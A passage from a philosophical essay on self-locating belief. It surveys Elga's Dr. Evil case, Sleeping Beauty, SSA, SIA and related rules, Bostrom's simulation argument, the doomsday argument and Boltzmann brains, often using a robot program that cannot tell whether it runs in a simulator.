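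An agent whose location is left open can still learn about it when it affects the percepts, as when a pigeon appears to the real camera but not in the simulator. But if the images never differ, and the actions have the same effects on them, a hypothesis in which the percepts come from the robot makes the same predictions as one in which they come from the simulator, and as a third in which the simulator was never switched on. Kusum's predictor gives weight to probability distributions rather than to the worlds that might produce them, so all three count as a single hypothesis. To have a belief about the number of runs, an agent would need hypotheses that specify what is running as well as what the agent will perceive. Infra-Bayesian physicalism takes this approach.

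## How to divide credence among copies that cannot be told apart

An agent may know exactly what the world is like, including how many copies of itself exist and where they are, and still not know which copy it is. Much of the debate about how it should then divide its credence goes back to a story in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a replica of his battlestation and put an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, inside. Dup has the same experiences as Dr. Evil at every moment, so he is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force's messages are always true.

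Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly 50% confident that he is Dup, and should surrender, even though the Force can't reach the real Dr. Evil. In Elga's view, Dr. Evil can no longer use his memories of being Dr. Evil to tell which of the two he is, because Dup has the same memories. Elga therefore rejects the reply that Dr. Evil can be sure who he is, and that Dup, who will be equally sure, is just unlucky to be wrong.

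### Equal credence within one world

Elga's general principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". His centred worlds specify a time as well as a world and an individual, so we can write them as triples (*w*, *i*, *t*). Two of them are similar if they share the same world *w* and the two individuals, at the times in question, are in states that feel exactly the same. If *C* is the agent's credence, the principle requires

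$$C(w,i,t) = C(w,j,s)$$

for every similar pair. Elga rejects as absurd a version without the restriction to one world. Under that version, you would have to give a world in which you are a deluded brain in a vat as much credence as the ordinary world, just because the two would feel the same.

If the delivery robot's program gives a credence of one half to the world where both the robot and the simulator are running, then under Elga's principle it should give a quarter to being each of the two copies. The principle doesn't determine whether the credence in that world should be more than half.

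Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, points out that the principle needs repairs. A centred world specifies everything, including the exact weight of every lorry on the road. If the program spreads its credence over a continuum of possible weights, every centred world gets zero credence, so the program satisfies the principle even if it is certain that it is in the robot. To avoid this, the principle has to cover broader properties, such as being the run in the robot and being the run in the simulator, wherever a world contains one of each.

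Weatherson also imagines a thousand duplicates in rooms whose colours change so gradually that nobody could tell any room from the next. If each duplicate thinks she is equally likely to be in either of any two neighbouring rooms, then one who sees green walls must think she is just as likely to be in a red room. He suggests counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from the same situations. This condition is unnecessary for a program, because its histories are strings of symbols, and two strings are either identical or not.

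### The coin and the coma

Elga argues for the principle with a case about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night but which has no effect on the duplication. He makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

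1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

Let *a* be his credence that he is Al. Claims 1 and 2 make the coin independent of who he is, so he gives 0.1*a* to "heads and Al" and 0.9(1 − *a*) to "tails and duplicate". Claim 3 then requires

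$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1$$

The only solution is *a* = 1/2. Elga extends the argument to any two similar centred worlds by asking what the agent should believe if it learned that it was in one of them.

To defend claim 3, Elga changes the experiment. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what he is assumed to learn in claim 3. Elga argues that this person has neither gained nor lost information about the coin since the night before, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

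Claim 1 is uncontroversial here because two people wake up however the coin lands. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, by contrast, the number of awakenings depends on the coin, and philosophers disagree about the right credence in heads. Weatherson finds claim 2 dubious but doesn't argue against it separately. The main dispute is about claim 3.

One objection is that Al remembers being Al and should trust his memory. He would then wake up in the coma experiment relieved and confident that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would wake up with the same memories and relief, and nine times out of ten the duplicate is the one who wakes. This is a good reply, but it relies on giving equal weight to everyone who might wake up, which is close to the principle Elga is trying to prove.

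*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that the defence of claim 3 is circular. The person who wakes has lost the information about who he is, but has gained the information that his identity matches the coin. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads should be the left-hand side of the equation above, which is 10% if *a* is 0.5 and 50% if *a* is 0.9. His credence therefore stays at 10% only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be either person.

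Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default, and dispute only that Elga has derived it. Elga told them by email that one could avoid the circularity by accepting claim 3 as a premise, if it seemed plausible independently of the principle. They agree, but don't find it independently plausible.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's main objection is that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but has a good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's ignorance of who he is resembles ignorance about the attack, and that the indifference principle turns a lack of evidence into a precise guide to action.

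Weatherson would represent Al's belief with a credal set. Al has no reason to treat the two hypotheses differently, so his range of credences for being Al should be the same as his range for being the duplicate. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0 to 1 all meet this condition. If there are more than two copies, Weatherson requires that swapping the copies around in any member of the set also gives a member of the set.

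In the coma experiment, Al's uncertainty about who he is also makes his credence in heads imprecise. If his credence in being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula above gives a credence in heads of about 3% to 31%. Weatherson offers a parallel for the seemingly odd idea that waking up could make a known 10% chance so vague. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses, so her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she is as uncertain about the die as she is about the horse.

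The parallel between Al and Jane shows that new information can make a precise credence vague, but not that Al should be as uncertain about who he is as Jane is about the horses. Azhar and colleagues think having no reason to favour either copy is enough to justify equal credence as a default, whereas Weatherson denies that having no reason to change a credence is a reason to keep it.

Weatherson adds that Elga must assume that indistinguishable copies have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that evidence depends on what one knows, so if the real Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence may rule out his being Dup. This view is of little use to a program, because even if the run in the robot had better evidence than the run in the simulator, its output would depend only on the history that they share.

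Equal credence causes more definite trouble when there are infinitely many copies. In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. Morgan doesn't know her serial number, which is 0 if she is the original, or how many times she has lost her memory. If she gives every serial number equal credence, each must have a probability of zero, although she is certain to have one of them. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true.

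Morgan also gets conflicting answers about whether *L* is at least as large as *R*. If *L* is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible values of *R* are small enough, so the probability is 0, and the same is true for every other value of *L*. But if *R* is 68, only 68 of the possible values of *L* are too small, so the probability is 1, and the same is true for every other value of *R*.

Some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, reject countable additivity, so Weatherson regards the case as strong evidence against Elga's principle but not a refutation. With a credal set, Morgan can use a range that starts at 0 and widens as *L* increases, so she never has to conclude that the probability is 0. Unequal weights would also help, such as giving less weight to copies that take more bits to describe.

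The trouble can arise even when only finitely many copies exist. Suppose Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus on a six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again for both of them. He continues, doubling the group each time, until he rolls a six. Everyone has the same experiences before the roll, and each person's chance of torture seems to be 1/6. But whenever the process ends, Dr. Evil has tortured more than half of all the Odysseuses. The fraction is 1 if it ends after one group, 2/3 after two and 4/7 after three. The conflict arises because the process could go on forever, even though the probability of that is zero.

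### What Dr. Evil should do

Suppose that destroying the Earth is worth 10 to Dr. Evil, torture is worth −40, and surrendering is worth 0 whoever he is. If *p* is his credence that he is Dup, refusing to surrender has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*. Refusing is better only if *p* is below 0.2.

| Credence in being Dup | Expected value of refusing | Best option |
|---|---|---|
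| 0.5 | −15 | Surrender |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −20 to −10 | Surrender, under every member of the set |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | −35 to 5 | Members disagree |
| 0 to 1 | −40 to 10 | Members disagree |

Under the worst-case rule, Dr. Evil surrenders in every row. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one credence in the range, so with the two widest ranges he may surrender or refuse. Every range that treats the two hypotheses alike includes 0.5, so this rule always permits an option that is best at equal credence. But with a wide range, it may rule out neither option. Weatherson accepts this drawback because he thinks ignorance of one's identity should provide little or no guidance.

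A very wide range of credences also prevents learning. Suppose the robot's program detects a smear on the lens, which is nine times as likely with the real camera as in the simulator. A credence of 0.5 in being the run in the robot rises to 0.9, and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0.86 to 0.93. But a range of 0 to 1 stays the same, because the smear cannot change a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

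Elga acknowledges that equal credence has an awkward consequence. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as him, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With 99 such brains, he could be any of 101 individuals. Refusing would have an expected value of (10 − 40)/101, about −0.3, and surrendering would have an expected value of −40 × 99/101, about −39, so he should refuse. The Force could create thousands of brains in response, and Dr. Evil could create millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

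If Dr. Evil's credal set were wide enough to include certainty of being any one of these individuals, the race to add brains would be pointless, because one brain on each side would already give both options a worst case of −40. But he could then no longer use the worst-case rule to choose between them.

### The simulation argument

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a broader indifference principle to argue that we may be living in a computer simulation. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to acquire enormous computing power. Let *f*ᵢ be the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulation contains as many people as an average civilisation does before it reaches that stage, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who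 live in simulations is

$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p f_i N}{f_p f_i N + 1}$$

For example, if 1% of civilisations survive, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 100 and *f*ₛᵢₘ is 100/101, or about 99%. Since *N* could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: *f*ₚ is close to 0, *f*ᵢ is close to 0, or *f*ₛᵢₘ is close to 1.

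Up to this point, the argument is only about what the world is like. Indifference enters at the next step, which Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, writes as

$$Cr(\text{SIM} \mid f_{\text{sim}} = x) = x$$

where *Cr* is a person's credence and SIM is the hypothesis that this person is simulated. Bostrom compares it to a stretch of junk DNA. If you know only that 60% of people carry a sequence with no visible effects, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. It follows that someone who is 70% confident that *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is close to 0 should be at least about 30% confident of being simulated. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom's own estimate is about 20%.

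Elga's principle applies only to exact duplicates, so it doesn't justify this step. Birch thinks it very unlikely that any simulated person has exactly the same experiences as a particular flesh-and-blood person.

Weatherson's 2003 paper *Are You a Sim?* shows why a broader principle is hard to state. He imagines a woman, Rat, who knows that over 90% of people like her are simulated. She has also had an experience, involving vodka, baseball and a stubbed toe, that almost nobody else has had. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Because the experience is rare, nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all humans are not, so over 85% of people are sumans. If Rat matched her credences to both fractions, she would be over 90% confident of being simulated and over 85% confident of being a suman. She would then have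 to be at least 75% confident of being a simulated suman, and therefore of never having had an experience she knows she has had.

According to Birch, Bostrom agrees that the principle applies only to a person's credences before they take their evidence into account. The argument then also needs the premise that our evidence is just as likely for a simulated person as for a human. Weatherson thinks people accept this premise because they have no reason to believe the evidence is more likely for one than for the other, which is not a reason to believe it is equally likely for both.

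Birch's own objection is that Bostrom's argument is sceptical about some evidence but not the rest. Bostrom relies on physics to estimate how many simulations a civilisation could run, but the indifference step assumes that our evidence doesn't show that we have real hands. If we are simulated, the physics we observe may be nothing like the physics of the computer running us. Birch accepts that an exact duplicate could consistently doubt who he was while trusting his science, because he and his original would have the same beliefs about the same world. The delivery robot's program is in roughly this position if the engineers have truthfully told both copies what is running.

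Replacing the indifference step with a credal set weakens Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose there are 100 people, 99 of them simulated, and we treat them all alike in Weatherson's sense. One possible set contains every distribution that gives half the credence to one person and divides the other half equally among the rest, together with all mixtures of these distributions. The credence in being simulated then ranges from 50%, when the distribution favours the unsimulated person, to over 99%, when it favours a simulated one. Someone who is 30% confident that 99% of people are simulated would have a credence of at least 15% in being simulated, compared with about 30% under Bostrom's principle. If the set contains every distribution, the minimum is 0 and the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that they are simulated.

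### A universe that simulates itself

Bostrom's formula counts the simulators and the people they simulate separately. Wolpert argues in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) that they could be the same people. He models a universe as a computer plus everything outside it, changing in discrete steps. One universe simulates another if its computer can calculate the other's state after any number of steps from any starting state. Wolpert proves that a universe can simulate itself if its laws are computable and it contains a universal computer with expandable memory. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions.

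Wolpert's proof that a computer can simulate itself uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use a complete description of itself as data. The computer has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, but this is possible because the simulation can lag behind the computer. Suppose the program has to calculate the state of the universe one minute after it starts, including its own memory. If the calculation takes an hour, the program finishes it 59 minutes after passing through that state.

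Everyone in such a universe would also be in the simulation, in the simulation within it, and so on. Wolpert considers all of these instances to be the same person, and thinks it is "meaningless to ask" which one is real. Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) explains that he also finds no mathematical reason why each level has to be weaker than the one above, so a chain of simulations could be infinite. Equal credence among infinitely many copies would bring back Morgan's problem. Wolpert similarly points out that no probability distribution can give the same probability to every computable universe of the kind he describes, because there are infinitely many of them. Elga's restriction to a single world avoids the difficulty with infinitely many universes, but not the one with infinitely many copies.

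### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

If Wolpert is right that identical instances are the same person, it is unclear what a copy would be uncertain about. McQueen and Müller (2026) describe two opposing views in *Realism about the external world*. On the usual view, a person is an embedded pattern, meaning a pattern of information realised in a particular brain at a particular place. Two copies of a pattern can be in different places, so Dr. Evil can be uncertain where he is.

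On the other view, Algorithmic Idealism, a person is an unembedded pattern. There is no further fact about which copy the person is, only a chance of each possible next state given the present one. In the simplest version, a variant of the universal prior determines these chances. Suppose the next image will show a pigeon if it comes from the robot's camera but not if it comes from the simulator. On the usual view, the program's credence in seeing a pigeon depends on its credence that it is in the robot. Under Algorithmic Idealism, the chance of a pigeon depends directly on the program's history, so the program doesn't have to count copies. But the theory requires rejecting the idea that the physical world is fundamental, and McQueen and Müller themselves disagree about whether it is coherent.

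Two copies with the same history, one run in the robot and the other in the simulator, differ only in their surroundings, in what they may see next and in the effects of their output. Dr. Evil and Dup differ in that the Force can torture only Dup.

An agent can sometimes take these differences into account without asking which copy it is. Dr. Evil and Dup will presumably make the same choice. If both refuse to surrender, one gains 10 and the other loses 40, so the total is −30, twice the −15 that equal credence gives. For a fixed number of copies, adding up the results for all of them always ranks the options in the same order as equal credence. If Dr. Evil cares only about himself, he has no reason to add up the results, so he still needs a credence about who he is. But if two runs never differ in what they receive, what they cause or what happens to them, a self-locating credence can't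 help the agent predict or choose anything.

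## Whether the fact that one is running is evidence

Assigning equal credence to being each copy in a world divides that world's probability among the copies, but doesn't determine how probable the world is. Suppose the engineers toss a fair coin while no copy of the delivery robot's program is running. If it lands heads, they start one copy, and if it lands tails, they start a hundred, numbered 1 to 100, all with the same history. A copy that knows this plan has to decide how confident to be that the coin landed tails.

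Bostrom named the two best-known approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent reasons as if it were chosen at random from all the observers that exist. Any member of either group would find itself running, so the credence in tails stays at 50%. The self-indication assumption (SIA), usually combined with SSA, also gives worlds more weight in proportion to the number of observers like the agent they contain. Tails then has a hundred times the weight of heads, so the credence in tails is 100/101, or about 99%.

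Now the copy learns that it is number 1. It was certain to have this number given heads, but only one of the hundred copies has it given tails. Its credence in tails drops from 50% to about 1% under SSA, and from 99% to 50% under SIA. The copy can't answer 50% both before and after learning its number if it updates by Bayes' theorem and thinks that, given tails, it is equally likely to have any of the hundred numbers. This holds even though the coin is fair and a copy numbered 1 exists either way.

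If the engineers repeated the experiment many times, about 99% of the copies would belong to tails groups, although half the tosses would land heads. SIA matches the frequency among copies and SSA matches the frequency among tosses.

### The rules in a common form

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, start with a prior probability for each possible world *w*. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of observers in *w*, and *m*(*w*) the number whose evidence matches the agent's. Each rule multiplies the prior probability of *w* by a factor η and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

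$$\eta_{SSA}(w)=\frac{m(w)}{n(w)}\qquad \eta_{SIA}(w)=m(w)\qquad \eta_{CC}(w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(w)\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } m(w)=0\end{cases}$$

CC is a third rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, under which it matters only whether somebody in the world has the agent's evidence.

Only SSA's factor contains *n*(*w*), so only SSA depends on a reference class, the set of things that count as observers. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether this class should include pangolins, ant colonies or supercomputers. The choice can change the answer. If a thousand unrelated programs are running whether the coin lands heads or tails, and they count as observers, SSA's factor is 1/1001 for heads and 100/1100 for tails.

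| Rule | Credence in tails on finding itself running | Credence in tails after learning it is copy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only the copies | 50% | 1% |
| SSA, counting the other programs too | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| SIA | 99% | 50% |
| CC | 50% | 50% |

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result when the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is combined with the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA multiplies a world's weight by *n*, the number of observers in the reference class. SSA multiplies it by *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of those observers who have the agent's evidence, so *n* cancels. He objects to SSA on its own because its results depend on the choice of reference class, which isn't a belief about the world and so shouldn't affect an agent's beliefs about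 it.

CC gives the tempting answer of 50% both times, but it ignores evidence that seems relevant. In an example that Isaacs and colleagues adapt from Ruth Weintraub, one of three people sees a red light if a coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. Seeing red seems to favour tails by two to one. Under CC, seeing red is not evidence for either outcome, because somebody sees red however the coin lands.

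### Conditioning on a complete memory

Neal's own proposal is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). The agent conditions on everything it remembers, however trivial, but only in the form "somebody in the universe has exactly these memories". It ignores the indexical fact that the memories are its own. The calculation is the same as CC's when the evidence is the agent's whole memory.

For the hundred exact copies, FNC gives tails 50%, since somebody has this history in either case. But suppose each copy's camera adds *b* random bits of noise to its next image. The odds of tails against heads become

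$$\frac{1-(1-2^{-b})^{100}}{2^{-b}}$$

With one bit, the chance that some copy sees a 0 is 50% under heads and nearly 100% under tails, so seeing a 0 raises the credence in tails to 67%. Seeing a 1 raises it just as much. With ten bits, the credence rises to about 99%, the same as under SIA.

Neal considers FNC more natural than SIA and expects the two to agree in most cases, because a person's memories contain so much detail that an exact duplicate is unlikely. He restricts his argument to universes small enough that a duplicate is unlikely to exist. This restriction is a problem when the agent is a program, since exact duplicates of software are common. It is also strange that noise unrelated to the coin should raise the credence in tails from 50% to 99%.

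### Sleeping Beauty

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, presents a similar problem about one person at different times. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. Elga argues that her credence in heads should be 1/3:

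1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she couldn't tell Monday from Tuesday. By Elga's indifference principle, "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" deserve equal credence.
2. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet has an even chance of landing heads. "Heads and Monday" therefore deserves the same credence as "tails and Monday".
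3. The three possibilities are equally likely, and only one of them includes heads.

SIA gives the same answer if wakings are counted in place of copies. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, as under SSA. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and in his view waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, because she already knew that she would wake up. Elga's answer also violates the Reflection principle, under which anyone who knows what credence they will have tomorrow should adopt it today. Elga treats the case as a counterexample to the principle.

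Lewis's answer also has a drawback. If Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings, then on learning that it is Monday she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this, arguing that she has learned something about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard views. On his hybrid model, her credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, which appears to violate Bayes' theorem.

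Some defenders of 1/2 face a further objection. Suppose a second coin determines whether Beauty's room is red on Monday and green on Tuesday, or the reverse. She had an even chance of ever seeing red if the first coin landed heads, and was certain to see it if that coin landed tails. Someone who updates on "Beauty sees red at some point" must therefore lower their credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 on seeing red, and likewise on seeing green. Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, finds it absurd for Beauty to keep a credence of 1/2 when she knows that opening her eyes will justify a lower one. Lewis can avoid this objection by applying SSA to her wakings, because half of them are red on average however the first coin lands. The objection still applies to FNC if Beauty's two wakings are identical until she opens her eyes.

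Daniel Singer argued in *Sleeping Beauty should be imprecise* (2014) that her evidence doesn't support any single number. He keeps the second step of Elga's argument but rejects the first. Let *q* be her credence that it is Monday, given tails. Her credence in heads is then

$$\frac{q}{1+q}$$

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3 if *q* is 1/2. If nothing in her evidence fixes *q*, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and her credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1/2. If *q* ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, her credence in heads would range from about 0.29 to 0.38. Singer's answer is similar to Weatherson's treatment of Dr. Evil. It explains why neither side can persuade the other, but only if one accepts the second step, which Lewis did not. The member of the credal set where *q* is 0 is also hard to defend, because it gives Monday a probability of zero, so Beauty couldn't update it on learning that it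 was Monday.

Betting arguments don't settle the matter by themselves, because Beauty may have to place the same bet twice.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. Before any experiment, a philosopher who uses SIA is a trillion times as confident in the first theory as in the second. If an experiment then seems to refute the first theory, and such experiments mislead one time in a million, the philosopher still favours that theory by a million to one.

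Neal thinks the answer depends on how the theories differ. If they agree on the size of the universe but disagree about how often intelligence evolves, he defends the philosopher's conclusion, because the theory with more species also makes it more likely that a species with exactly our memories would evolve. If the theories disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the story is too extreme to support any clear conclusion. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) points out that the story also assumes there is no multiverse with varied laws. If crowded and sparse universes both exist, nearly all observers are in the crowded ones, and a person could expect to be in one without using SIA.

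Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, try to keep the counting but avoid the presumption. They imagine a huge list of universes generated with the probabilities that a theory assigns. An observer should reason as if chosen at random from everyone on the list in the same subjective state, that is, with the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. Suppose a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. Multiplying each probability by the number of observers gives weights of 1/3 and 4/3, so the chance of a heart attack is (1/3 + 2/3)/(5/3), or 60%.

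Within a single theory, Azhar and colleagues weight possible universes as SIA does, because this maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. On this weighting, a copy of the robot's program should be 99% confident of tails. When comparing theories, they reject SIA and don't let a theory gain credence by predicting more observers.

It isn't clear that the credence should depend on whether the two cases belong to one theory or two. Suppose the engineers replace the coin with a distant digit of π, starting one copy if it is even and a hundred if it is odd. No physical theory assigns a chance of one half to the digit being odd, so the two cases look like rival theories and the credence would stay at 50%. Yet the copies are as ignorant of the digit as they were of the coin. Neal says that readers of his coin examples may substitute a digit of π, since he expects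 the answer to be the same.

### Infinite worlds

SIA can fail even if every possible world is finite. Suppose the engineers toss the coin until it lands heads and start 2ᵏ copies if this takes *k* tosses. The probability of needing *k* tosses is 2⁻ᵏ, so every value of *k* has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1. These weights add up to infinity, so they can't be rescaled into probabilities. SIA also makes a hypothesis with infinitely many copies outweigh every finite one unless its prior probability is zero.

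Bostrom notes in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002) that standard Big Bang cosmology implies an infinite universe if space is flat or open and has the simplest topology. In such a universe, SSA's fraction is undefined because both *m* and *n* are infinite. Cosmologists call the task of defining probabilities in these cases the measure problem, and Azhar and colleagues set it aside.

CC and FNC still give answers in an infinite world, but those answers are of little use. If two theories both imply that every possible observation occurs somewhere, the fact that somebody made this one can't favour either theory. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki accept a similar conclusion, since they hold that all we know from our data is that the data occur at least once. Azhar and colleagues reply with a textbook problem about two urns, one with 2 white balls out of 10 and the other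 with 8. Someone who draws a white ball from an unknown urn should be 80% confident that it is the second. But if they use only the fact that the urn contains a white ball, they learn nothing about which urn it is, because both contain white balls.

### The doomsday argument

Under SSA, the probability drops from 50% to 1% when the agent learns its copy number, which is a small version of the doomsday argument. A person alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, such an early rank is more likely if there will never be many more humans. According to *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, several people discovered the argument independently, including Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie.

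Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in the year 2200. Otherwise, humans will colonise the universe and last a billion years. If that future contains a billion times as many people, SSA multiplies the odds of destruction by a billion, from about one in a million to a thousand to one in favour. SIA cancels this effect because it multiplies the odds of the long future by the same factor.

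Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept the doomsday argument and support SSA. They derive it from a rule called full indexical conditioning, which Neal had mentioned as an alternative to FNC. An observer named Alice has two pieces of evidence: somebody with exactly her memories exists, and a random selection from all observers would have picked her. Let ε be the tiny chance that any given observer has her memories. If there are *M* observers,

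$$P(\text{exists and selected}) \approx \varepsilon M\times\frac{1}{M}=\varepsilon$$

So Alice has no reason to favor crowded worlds. If her memories include her birth rank, only the person with that rank could be Alice. The first term is then just ε, and the product is ε/*N*, where *N* is the number of people who will ever live.

Brewer and colleagues show that FNC can lead an agent to presumptuous conclusions with almost no other evidence. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing of astronomy. Her prior for the chance that life arises at a suitable site gives equal probability to every order of magnitude, down to some tiny lower limit. Under FNC, her existence alone makes her 99.9% confident that the chance is above one in a thousand. Under the rule Brewer and colleagues use, she excludes only values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

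They also argue that the reference class doesn't matter provided it is large enough. If Alice is Welsh, she has evidence that the Welsh fraction of Britain's population is high. Enlarging the class from Britain to the world only multiplies this fraction by Britain's share of the world's population. That is correct, but the second fraction can depend on which hypothesis is true. In the coin case, the copies make up about 0.1% of all running programs after heads and 9% after tails, so including the other programs raises the credence in tails from 50% to 98.9%.

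SSA can also seem to give an agent power over chance. Bostrom illustrated this with stories about Adam and Eve, whose choice to have children determines whether billions of people will follow them. Suppose copy 1 knows that it is the first and holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. It firmly resolves to make a million more copies unless it wins. Winning would make it the only copy, while losing would make it one of 1,000,001, so the odds of winning are

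$$\frac{0.001\times 1}{0.999\times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001}}\approx 1{,}001$$

The copy should be 99.9% confident of winning, merely because of what it plans to do if it loses. A narrower reference class, containing only copies that know they are the first, would bring the figure back to 0.1%. This class would also remove the doomsday effect, but Brewer and colleagues hold that it is so narrow that it gives wrong answers to questions about the whole population.

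### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms from random fluctuations, with memories of a past it never had. Azhar and colleagues explain that the standard model of cosmology leads to an empty, expanding universe with a very low but non-zero temperature. If that phase lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains with any given set of memories will vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same memories. By the same reasoning, chips that run *G* on the robot's exact history would form by chance.

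Both SSA and SIA imply that in such a universe you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Nearly all of these brains dissolve almost at once, but remembering that you survived the last second doesn't refute the theory, because that memory could be a fluctuation too. So could the astronomical data that supported the theory.

SIA greatly raises the credence of a theory that predicts many Boltzmann brains, because so many observers would then have your memories. SSA with a broad reference class lowers it, because most Boltzmann brains have scrambled memories and orderly memories like yours would be very rare. The physicist Don Page similarly argued that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule such theories out. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because his argument seems to assume that the reader could follow it even as a Boltzmann brain.

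They themselves argue that either the theory is false and you are an ordinary observer, or it is true and you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain that can't do science. The theory is useless to a scientist in either case, so they reject it without claiming that it is false. Srednicki and Hartle would keep the theory and assume that we are among the rare ordinary observers. Azhar and colleagues object that a similar assumption could protect almost any theory from evidence against it.

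### Why existence can count as evidence

Ian Hacking and Roger White argued that the existence of life in our universe is not evidence for other universes. Hacking compared the inference to a gambler's seeing a double six and concluding that there must have been many earlier rolls. The gambler is mistaken because earlier rolls don't make a double six on this roll any more likely.

Isaacs and colleagues reply that "my universe" differs from "this roll", because a universe without observers contains nobody who could call it "my universe". In one of their examples, the chance of one universe is 2/3 and the chance of four is 1/3, and each universe has a 1/10 chance of containing an observer. The chance of at least one observer is 10% with one universe and about 34% with four. When you learn that you exist, your credence in four universes rises from 33% to about 63% under SSA and to 67% under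 SIA. If every universe were certain to contain an observer, your credence would stay at 33% under SSA but still rise to 67% under SIA.

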